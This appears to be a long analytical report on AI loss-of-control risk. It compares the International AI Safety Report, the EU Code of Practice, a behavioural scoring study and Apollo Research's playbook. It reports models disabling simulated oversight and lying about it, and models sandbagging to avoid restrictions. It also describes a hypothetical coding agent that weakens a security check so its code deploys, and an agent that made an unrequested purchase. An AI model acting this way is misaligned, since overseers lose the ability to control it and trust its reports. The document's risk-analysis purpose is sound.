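| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
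| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises each time they transfer more control to an AI system. A factual error by a simple processor only produces wrong text, but the same error in a tool call can lead the system to pick the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, later steps can build on the mistake. At the highest level of autonomy, a system can freely write and run code, so it might override human control altogether. They therefore recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

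Mitchell and colleagues drew on research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports to identify values such as accuracy and safety, then judged how more autonomy would affect each one. Their conclusion is plausible, but they didn't measure how often systems at each level of autonomy cause accidents, so it doesn't show how much risk each level adds. They also find that autonomy increases some benefits.

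The paper also doesn't make clear where the top level begins. In the table, a system reaches it by creating and running new code, but elsewhere the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sealed test environment would meet the first description but arguably not the second. The constraints probably matter more for loss of control than who wrote the code.

The scale does not measure generality. The paper lists versatility, which includes the number of domains and tasks a system can handle, as a separate feature of agents. A narrow system could therefore be fully autonomous, and a very general one could be a simple processor.

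### Can tools stay tools?

A common objection to relying on passive AI is that users have good reasons to make it active. Suppose the invoice firm buys a system that only recommends which bills to pay. An employee who has accepted every recommendation for six months could write a short script that sends the payments automatically, which would turn the system into an agent without changing the model.

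Developers have the same incentive, since a system that does the work is worth more than one that gives advice. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI that autonomously completes tasks that take days or weeks, as a smart employee would. He imagines millions of copies working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Aguirre anticipates much of this. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it so. Under his proposal, a developer can't claim the safe harbour for passive AI if a modest modification would let the system act alone. He also suggests that developers could train models with little ability to plan, or build question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do.

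These rules close the loophole, but few capable general models would qualify as passive under them. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, for example, but also notes that software wrappers can turn language models into agents. The objection shows only that autonomy is difficult to remove by changing the model alone, because anyone with access to the model may be able to add it back. Autonomy may still be necessary for a takeover. Aguirre's example of an executive who only clicks "yes" is a harder case, since a person formally approves every action and control is still lost.

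### Does any single system need to be general?

In a 2019 report, the researcher Eric Drexler argued that general competence doesn't require a general agent. His model, comprehensive AI services, consists of many systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a component or testing a program. Developing new services is one of the tasks, so the collection can keep gaining abilities. It could eventually do almost anything a general agent could, even if no single service had broad competence or long-term goals.

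Aguirre welcomes this as a safer way to build AI. If separate components do the work and people can monitor what passes between them, only the whole collection is highly general and capable, and it stays under human control. But the model is also a problem for his claim, because a company could connect the services to run without human approval, and the result might escape control just as a single general agent could. An inspector who tested each service separately would find none strong in all three properties.

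The natural reply is to judge the collection as one system, as Carlsmith does. Aguirre already does this when he counts computing power, adding up all the models that contribute to an output. Generality could then still be necessary, but as a property of the collection. Whether people keep control would depend largely on how the services are connected and who can interrupt them.

Narrow systems with dangerous skills challenge Aguirre's case more directly. Aguirre accepts that an expert virology system, even a narrow and passive one, should probably face stricter regulation than its number of strong properties implies. Such a system could help someone cause terrible harm, but this would be misuse, and its operators might be able to shut it down at any time. The specialised, self-copying hacking system in Carlsmith's example could also get out of control.

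Even simple software can escape its author's control. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet much more aggressively than he had intended. He couldn't call it back, although it had no intelligence or generality in Aguirre's sense. Administrators got rid of it within days, partly because it could only spread and had no other way in once they had closed the security holes it used.

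A general system would have more ways to respond. If people closed one security hole, it might rent servers, deceive an employee or look for a different kind of weakness, and they couldn't list all its options in advance. Generality therefore mainly makes control harder to regain. It isn't necessary for loss of control under the EU definition, which only requires that people be unable to direct or stop a system. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition, which requires recovery to be extremely costly or impossible, generality is closer to necessary, though not strictly so, because a narrow system that had copied itself onto enough computers could be almost as hard to remove.

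## Capabilities and their use in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* covers what an AI system would have to be able to do to escape human control, and why it would do it, whereas Aguirre asks which kinds of AI system companies should not build. Yoshua Bengio chaired the 96 experts who contributed to the first edition (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026.

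### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. In *passive* loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop meaningfully overseeing them. Aguirre's executive who only clicks "yes" is an example. People may stop because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to check, or because they trust the systems too much. Competition can also push a company or government to delegate more than it would like.

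In *active* loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do this, or the behavior may be unintended. The experts focus on active loss, as most of the literature does, and acknowledge that passive loss has received particularly little study.

The International AI Safety Report says the likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on whether AI systems develop capabilities that would let them undermine human control, and whether any systems use those capabilities to do so.

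### The control-undermining capabilities

The 2025 edition lists ten capabilities that researchers have proposed as relevant. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), keeps six of them, replaces one and leaves three out.

| Capability in 2025 | What the system can do | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent capabilities | Act autonomously, make and carry out plans, delegate, use many tools, and pursue short-term and long-term goals across several domains | Kept, with the addition that it can do so despite obstacles |
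| Deception | Behave in ways that systematically give others false beliefs | Kept, and now explicitly includes beliefs about the system's own aims and actions |
| Scheming | Find ways to reach its goals that involve evading oversight | Replaced by oversight evasion, meaning behaviour that gets round or disables monitoring |
| Theory of mind | Infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | Kept |
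| Situational awareness | Find and use information about itself, how people can modify it and where it is running | Kept |
| Persuasion | Persuade people to do or believe things | Kept |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Create or maintain copies or variants of itself in different circumstances | Kept |
| AI development | Modify itself or build other AI systems with greater capabilities | Left out |
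| Offensive cyber capabilities | Develop and use cyberweapons or other means of attack | Left out |
| General R&D | Do research and develop technology in a range of fields | Left out |

Both editions define these capabilities by what a system does, so a word like "deception" doesn't imply that the system is conscious. The omissions in 2026 matter less because Bengio, Clare and colleagues don't claim their list is complete. Elsewhere in the chapter, they discuss cyberattacks as a way for a system to resist shutdown, and mention that automating AI research could accelerate loss of control.

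The 2025 International AI Safety Report doesn't treat any single capability as necessary for loss of control, and says it is unclear which combinations, if any, would be enough. Some capabilities can also lead to others. For example, a system that was good at AI development but poor at persuasion could build a more persuasive successor. The level of capability required also depends on the system's environment. It is lower if people have connected the system to critical infrastructure, and higher if safeguards are better.

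The 2026 edition is more definite. Bengio, Clare and colleagues still find no agreement on the exact combination or level of capabilities required, but they write that a system would need, among other things, to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. They think it would probably also have to operate autonomously for long periods, which makes autonomy close to necessary. Self-replication is not necessary in their view, since they treat it as only one example of how a system could survive attempts to shut it down.

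### Why a system would use them

If a system is sufficiently capable and lacks adequate safeguards, one person could give up control on everyone's behalf by instructing it to resist interference and ignore later requests. That person might want to cause harm, or might believe that humanity should make way for superior AI, a view that the 2025 edition attributes to a founding figure in modern machine learning. There is little evidence about how many people would want to do this.

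The more common concern is misalignment. The 2025 edition gives the same two main causes as Carlsmith: feedback that rewards the wrong thing, and systems that learn the wrong lesson from training. In one study of the first problem, people had limited time to rate an AI system's summaries. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, including some with fake quotations.

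The experts illustrate the second problem with a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off only when its owner is home. An AI system with situational awareness could similarly learn to behave well only when people are watching. In January 2025, the experts had little evidence of how likely this was in practice.

The International AI Safety Report also discusses mathematical models that support the idea of instrumental convergence. However, some of the key models assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way, which the report's experts say is wrong. The models therefore suggest that many goals would lead a system to undermine control, but they don't show how often training produces such goals.

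### What the 2026 edition changed

The second edition clarified that a loss of control need not be permanent and added a third factor. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, a system needs sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. They write that all three "would need to be present", which is a stronger claim than saying that the likelihood depends on them.

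Three features of the environment matter most. *Criticality* is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as an energy grid. *Access* and *permissions* are close to what Stix and colleagues call affordances and permissions. A system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, while a customer service chatbot could not. The 2025 edition mentioned such access only as a factor in how much capability a system needs. Listing it separately is an improvement because a company can remove an agent's access to a server without retraining the model.

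The role of the third factor, an enabling environment, is less clear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues present it as a requirement, but then describe its features as affecting how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. Both can be true if a system needs some access to act at all, and any further access makes a loss of control more likely and more severe.

The evidence had also grown. Before the 2025 edition, tests of OpenAI's o1 model had found rudimentary versions of several capabilities on the list. By the 2026 edition, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" in laboratory tests had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. These results show that the behaviour is possible, but the set-ups strongly encouraged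 it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues add that models in such experiments typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

The International AI Safety Report identifies two gaps that matter for pathway modelling. Detailed threat models are lacking, and capabilities "may interact in ways that are not yet well understood". For example, a system that can't break into a server might be able to persuade an employee to give it the password. Separate tests of hacking and persuasion might each find an acceptable level of risk, although the two skills together get the system in. Even if experts agreed on a danger threshold for each capability, it would be hard to tell when a system had crossed it. In fault-tree terms, experts can list many of the lower events but can't yet say how most of them combine.

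### How long the "not yet" judgement lasted

According to the International AI Safety Report, experts agreed in January 2025 that existing systems lacked the capabilities to create any meaningful risk of active loss of control. That judgement was already slightly out of date on publication, because OpenAI had announced much stronger test results for its o3 model after the writing finished on 5 December 2024. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep these results in mind when reading the report's risk assessments. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cited the Safety Report and repeated that capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control".

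The February 2026 edition came to the same conclusion, partly because AI agents could not yet work on their own for long. They failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes control-undermining capabilities and behaviours as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and as early warnings of loss of control. Agents had become more autonomous, and new AI models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Developers were also increasingly using AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so their staff might struggle to understand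 and check the oversight. Passive loss of control could then make active loss harder to notice.

This later evidence weakens the February judgement. Some of the capabilities that systems lacked have improved, and the tests behind the judgement have become less reliable because a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues therefore make developing evaluations that still work on such models a research priority. The later evidence doesn't show that a system could escape control in a way that would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. But the judgement that systems weren't capable enough was based on the evidence available in February 2026, and it would need fresh support to justify confidence now.

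### Where the seven attributes appear

| Attribute | In 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Capability (agent capabilities) | Capability (agentic capabilities) |
| Generality | Part of agent capabilities and general R&D; also assumed, since the report covers only general-purpose AI | Mostly assumed, for the same reason |
| Operating speed | A cause of passive loss | Missing from the loss-of-control chapter |
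| Parallel copies | Missing, except as a result of self-replication | The same, though the chapter on reliability covers agents that fail together |
| Self-replication | Capability | Capability |
| Opacity | A cause of passive loss, and a result of deception and scheming | A result of deception and oversight evasion |
| Access to resources | Affects how much capability a system needs | Feature of deployment |

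Speed and parallel copies are the clearest omissions, probably because both editions mainly list what a system can do, while speed and the number of copies affect how much it gets done. A thousand agents that can each deceive people have the same capability as one such agent, but they are much harder to supervise. The 2026 edition warns that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time, but treats this as a reliability problem.

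The 2026 list also treats opacity more narrowly than everyday usage does, as the result of what a system does to avoid oversight. A model that isn't hiding anything can be just as hard to understand, but the report discusses this separately as a general problem for risk management.

### An attempt to measure the factors

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to turn this kind of analysis into a score. They drew on theories from psychology and criminology that attribute harmful behaviour to a combination of motivation, ability and weak control. Their framework has three factors (misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion), divided into 13 aspects in total.

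| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity (exploring beyond the task), self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias (favouring AI over people), sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging (hiding capabilities), deception, persuasion, sabotage of control mechanisms |

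They tested 13 language models from eight developers on 29 tasks. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each aspect received a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores indicating more risk. Huang and colleagues averaged the aspects within each factor to get *M* for motive, *C* for capability and *E* for evasion, then multiplied the results:

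loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

To see whether the score predicted anything, they put the same models through 400 simulated cases in closed test environments. The cases covered four kinds of risk: agents extending their own capabilities without authorisation, sabotaging rival processes, pursuing hidden aims, or working with other agents to get round restrictions. Each kind had five scenarios, with 20 versions of each. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the dangerous action and a monitor run by the older model GPT-4.1 missed it.

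The models' overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These are not probabilities, and they are low partly because multiplying fractions gives small numbers, so a model that scored 0.5 on every factor would get only 0.125. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It fell to 0.57 when Huang and colleagues compared individual scenarios as well as models. The score is therefore better at showing which models fail more often than at predicting in which scenarios a particular model will fail.

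Models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness but only 0.18 on sandbagging and 0.21 on sabotage, so most could recognise monitoring, though far fewer acted against it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its higher evasion scores. This supports the Safety Report's point that capability alone doesn't determine the risk.

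The 0.84 warrants caution. With 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models come from one family. Some of the simulated cases also told the agent to misbehave, including one that instructed it to keep a hidden copy of a malware sample. An agent that did so may have been following bad instructions rather than acting on a misaligned motive of its own. Some of the measures are also questionable. For example, one of the two curiosity tasks counts how often a model asks for clarification of an ambiguous request, which is usually what a user would want.

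### Do the factors multiply, add or substitute?

Huang and colleagues multiply the factors because they assume that loss of control requires all three. They report no comparison with a score that adds the factors, and they leave more detailed interactions for future work. The correlation shows that the combined score is useful, but not that the factors should be multiplied.

Each factor is necessary only in that a score of zero on it makes the total zero. Above zero, one factor can make up for another. A model with a motive score of 0.2 and an evasion score of 0.8 gets the same total as one with 0.4 for both, if their capabilities are equal. Huang and colleagues average the aspects within each factor, so one aspect can fully make up for another. A model with no autonomy could still get a capability score of 0.5 if it scored 0.75 on both cyber and weapons-related capabilities. Autonomy is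 therefore not necessary in the overall score, but it can be in the score for a single scenario, which uses only one aspect of each factor.

One experiment in the study comes closer to testing how the factors combine. Qwen3.5-27B initially failed in 32% of cases. Extra training to reduce its misaligned motives lowered this to 25%, and telling the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at lowered it to 30%. Both measures together lowered it to 22%.

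If each measure reduced the failure rate by a fixed proportion, the combined rate should be 0.32 × (0.25 ÷ 0.32) × (0.30 ÷ 0.32) ≈ 0.234. If each subtracted a fixed number of percentage points, it should be 0.32 − 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.23. Both predictions are about 23%, so we can't tell from the result which assumption is right. A better test would be to bring one factor close to zero, keep the other two high and see whether the failures stopped.

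Even that test would have a problem with evasion, because a case counts as a failure only if the monitor misses it. An agent that always gets caught would therefore pass the test, whatever damage it does.

### Is "capability plus use" a finding?

The Safety Report's two original factors have a similar problem. Active loss of control means that a system behaves in ways that undermine human control, so the system must have the ability to do this and must use it. Both requirements follow from the definition, so no experiment could find a case of active loss without them.

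The capability requirement is especially hard to disprove because the level required depends on the safeguards. If a very simple program escaped, as Robert Morris's worm did in 1988, one could always say that it was capable enough for the poorly protected network it was on.

Separating capability from use is still useful because it shows that developers could try to change what systems tend to do, as well as limit what they can do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* observes that accounts focused on dangerous capabilities often propose limiting those capabilities. Researchers still need to find out which capabilities are enough in which settings, and how often training produces systems that use them against people.

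Misalignment, by contrast, does not follow from the definition. A system could undermine everyone else's control because its owner told it to. The Safety Report allows for this, but the three-factor score accounts for it poorly, since an obedient system might score low on motive and still be dangerous.

Passive loss requires neither factor. In the earlier example, the firm whose owner relies on a question-answering tool loses control of its payments even though the tool doesn't deceive anyone, copy itself or resist shutdown.

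## The EU Code of Practice and its list of risk sources

Many of the capabilities listed in the International AI Safety Report, which has no legal force, also appear in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report, helped lead the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists 37 possible sources of large-scale risk, including six of the seven attributes in some form.

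### Whom the chapter covers and what binds them

The chapter covers only general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers (companies that put a model on the market). In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

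The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta hasn't signed. Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), still applies to all of these companies and requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources". A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies.

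The Code's stated objectives include the caveat that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) makes a stronger claim, describing signatories who follow the Code as benefiting from a presumption that they comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the preferred first step, with formal powers available if those fail.

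In late August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set concerned safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These requests are a preliminary step, so they don't yet show what kind of risk modelling the Commission would reject.

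### From risk sources to pathways

The Code defines a systemic risk source in almost the same way as Chin defines a risk source. It also defines systemic risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, so signatories have in effect promised to build pathway models.

A provider first lists the risks its model could pose. It then decides which are systemic by looking at each risk's nature (Appendix 1.2) and sources (Appendix 1.3). To these it must add the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For every risk it has identified, the provider writes scenarios, tests the model, models the pathways and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

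Loss of control is one of the four specified risks, so a provider can't exclude it by arguing that its model lacks a particular attribute. The Code directs providers to use the list of sources when they decide whether other risks are systemic, but it doesn't expressly direct them to use it for loss of control. A careful provider would do so anyway, because building a loss-of-control scenario requires identifying what could cause it.

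### Where Appendix 1.3 puts the attributes

The appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources". The last group is much broader than Apollo Research's notion of an affordance because it also includes the number of users and the motives of potential attackers.

| Attribute | Entry in Appendix 1.3 | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Operating autonomously | Capabilities |
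| Autonomy, again | Level of human oversight, with "degree of model autonomy" as the example | Affordances and other sources |
| Generality | No entry of its own; learning new tasks comes closest | Capabilities |
| Operating speed | An effect of access to computing power, and an example of scalability ("rapid inference") | Affordances and other sources |
| Parallel copies | An example of scalability ("parallelisation") | Affordances and other sources |
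| Self-replication | Shares an entry with self-improvement and changing its own implementation environment | Capabilities |
| Opacity | Lack of appropriate explainability or transparency | Affordances and other sources |
| Access to resources | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems | Affordances and other sources |

The list has two entries for autonomy, one for a model's ability to work unaided and one for people's willingness to let it. It similarly classes the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance.

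The Code treats opacity more broadly than the Safety Report's 2026 list of capabilities, since it also counts models that hide nothing but are hard to understand. Another part of the chapter gives the example of a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow, which is the kind of change a provider should report to the AI Office.

The Code mentions speed and parallel copies only as examples in brackets, so a provider could discuss scalability only in terms of how much data its model processes and never mention how many agents run at once. The Safety Report's loss-of-control chapter covers speed and parallel copies even less.

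The entry for self-replication also covers self-improvement, which can give a model new abilities, whereas copying only produces more of the same model. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the AI Act's purpose, also includes models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks that international approaches have identified. It describes autonomy and access to tools instead as conditions that influence systemic risk in general.

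The Code's incident-reporting rules are more concrete. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider must report it within five days of learning of that involvement. Such breaches include a model transferring its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of secure storage. This could be a step in self-replication, though the model would also need somewhere to run.

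The list has no entry for generality because it applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The Act defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) criticises this part of the Act as ambiguous about biological models, which could pose some of the risks that the Code covers. The self-copying hacking system in Carlsmith's example might fall outside the Act's chapter on general-purpose models because it is specialised, however much damage it did. The generality requirement is a decision about what to regulate, not evidence that people can lose control only of general systems.

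### Essential and contributing characteristics

Appendix 1.2 lists characteristics of risks, not of AI systems. Three are essential, and they come from the Act's definition of systemic risk:

- the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models
- it has a significant impact on the EU market
- that impact can spread at scale across the value chain, for example to companies that build products on the model

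The Code lists six other characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic but are not essential. A risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, set off other risks, be hard or impossible to reverse, or allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm.

A risk must have the essential characteristics to be legally classed as systemic, but a loss of control can happen without them. If the invoice firm lost control of its payment agent, the EU market would barely be affected, so the risk would not be systemic even though the firm had lost control. The essential characteristics therefore differ from necessary attributes, whose removal blocks the pathway.

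High velocity is only a contributing characteristic, so a risk that builds up over years can still be systemic. A provider also can't infer a risk's velocity from the system's operating speed. An agent working at human pace could delete a hospital network's records with a single command, and the harm would be immediate. Thousands of very fast agents could make a country's software a little harder to maintain each month, and the harm might take a decade to appear.

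Irreversibility is a contributing characteristic too. This fits the Code's definition of loss of control, which says nothing about recovery.

### "May emerge from"

Appendix 1.4 of the EU Code of Practice defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. It adds that such risks "may emerge from" misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in goals, power-seeking, or autonomously creating or improving AI.

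The wording doesn't support drawing the list as an OR gate with eight inputs. Self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, isn't enough by itself, since the model might recognise the test and behave well anyway. The wording also doesn't imply that the eight sources are the only ones. None of them is therefore necessary or sufficient, and a provider that found none of them would not have ruled out a loss of control.

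Self-replication is the only one of the seven attributes listed directly in the definition. Speed, parallel copies, opacity and access to resources are missing, and autonomy appears only in connection with building AI. The neighbouring definition of cyber offence does include automation and the scaling of attacks. Someone who read only Appendix 1.4 might conclude that loss of control depends mainly on a model's goals and whether it can change or copy itself.

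Other definitions give the missing attributes more weight. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which deals with AI that developers use inside their own companies, defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. Speed matters under this definition because people must act in time, and opacity matters because they must be able to audit the changes.

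### Classifying a coding agent

Suppose a provider sells a coding agent based on its own model. A customer runs 300 instances of the agent at once and lets them take tasks from a queue, write and test code, and deploy changes to its live software without review. In the provider's loss-of-control scenario, a security check keeps rejecting one instance's code, so the instance weakens the check. The other instances then deploy changes that the check would have stopped. By the time the engineers notice, they can't tell which changes to undo, and the customer's business depends on software that only the agents still maintain.

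| What the provider knows | What it would record from Appendix 1.3 |
|---|---|
| The agent can work for hours without help | Operating autonomously; long-horizon planning |
| Nobody reviews the changes before they go live | Level of human oversight |
| The agent can run programs and edit the customer's systems | Ability to use tools; access to tools |
| It can alter the checks on its own work | Changing its own implementation environment; possibly evading human oversight |
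| In tests, it sometimes weakened a check to finish a task | Misalignment with human intent |
| 300 instances run at once, each faster than an engineer | Scalability; access to computing power |
| Engineers often can't tell why it made a change | Lack of explainability |

The agent never copies itself, since the customer starts every instance. The provider would still record the entry that includes self-replication, because that entry also covers changing the implementation environment. Anyone comparing providers by their recorded entries would wrongly conclude that this agent copies itself.

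The table also gives no weights, so it doesn't show whether the missing review matters more than the 300 instances, or whether either matters as much as the agent's tendency to weaken checks.

Interactions between attributes are a bigger problem. Say the customer's engineers could properly review 100 changes a day, and each instance makes 20. With five instances, they could review everything. With 300, there would be 6,000 changes a day, and they could review fewer than 2%. Five instances working 60 times as fast would produce the same backlog. In this example, speed and the number of copies are interchangeable, and they matter because they determine whether oversight is possible. A provider would find this out by modelling the pathway, which the Code requires, but not by filling in the table. The Code calls for "state-of-the-art" modelling methods but doesn't specify any.

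The provider must also define its own measurable risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. These must be based on capabilities, but the provider may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. If the customer went from 5 instances to 300, no capability would change, so a tier based only on capabilities would not reflect the increase. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change in affordances or use has materially undermined its case that the risk is acceptable.

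That rule works only if the provider learns about the change. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen the existing information gaps between model developers, the developers who build systems on those models, and users. Here the provider sells the agent itself and can see how many instances are running. If another company had built the agent, the provider might know only that someone was using its model heavily.

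### Should the list be ranked?

An open list makes sense when nobody knows which combinations of attributes are dangerous. The Safety Report's two original requirements, capability and its harmful use, are too general to show a provider what to test, and experts don't agree on anything much more specific. A closed list would also be easier to evade. For example, if the Code counted only systems that act without human approval, a company could have an employee approve 6,000 actions a day and claim that its agent wasn't autonomous. The Code guards against this by describing its list of sources as non-exhaustive and by asking signatories to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

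*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes the Code as a compromise between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted equal attention to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. This may help explain why the Code lists discriminatory bias and hallucination alongside power-seeking. Bias and hallucination are reasonable sources of systemic risk, but few providers would start with them when modelling a loss of control.

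The list of 37 unranked sources gives providers little guidance on what to prioritize. The sources form 666 possible pairs and 7,770 possible groups of three, more than any provider can test. Providers may therefore concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure.

Some evidence suggests that existing tests neglect the risk sources most relevant to loss of control. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities in the Code. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. However, most of these benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, and the study left out the specialised safety tests that developers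 also run. The benchmarks are also older than the Code, so its list of risk sources can't have caused the gap, but the list gives providers no guidance on which part to fill first.

Double counting is harder to defend. If an evaluator gave the coding agent one point for every source, its ability to work alone would count twice, under autonomous operation and under long-horizon planning, while the 300 instances might count only once, under scalability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a similar earlier catalogue, acknowledges that some of its categories overlap. Overlap is harmless in a checklist, where the aim is to miss nothing, but it distorts a total score.

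Some apparent duplicates need to stay separate, so deleting duplicates wouldn't fix the total. An agent that can work alone but has to wait for approval can't act unsupervised, and neither can one that has permission but keeps getting stuck. Acting unsupervised requires both the capability and the lack of oversight, so an AND gate should join them. Adding their points would give a very capable agent under strict supervision a high score for autonomy that it can't use.

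The Code could keep its open list and still ask providers to say which sources each pathway requires and which only make it worse. The drafters recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and a review could add this request. Until then, each provider decides for itself, and outsiders will struggle to compare the results. Providers send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

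## Access to resources and permissions in Apollo Research's playbook

The EU Code does not rank its 37 risk sources. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published in November 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research recommend starting with an AI system's access to resources and permissions. They argue that a company can restrict this access today, while researchers are still debating which of the system's capabilities are dangerous. They also include access in a condition they consider necessary for loss of control.

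### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues sort events by *severity*, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm requires stopping both the AI system from doing further damage and any process it has already set off. They compare this to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up. An event can therefore have low persistence and still leave permanent damage.

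A *deviation* causes some harm but is easy to contain. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent once made a purchase without asking, although the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, like human extinction. Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control, though they think some may be early warnings of it.

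Apollo Research's playbook sets the threshold between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Under that lower threshold, an AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power network would count as a loss of control rather than a deviation.

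### Putting a price on 12 scenarios

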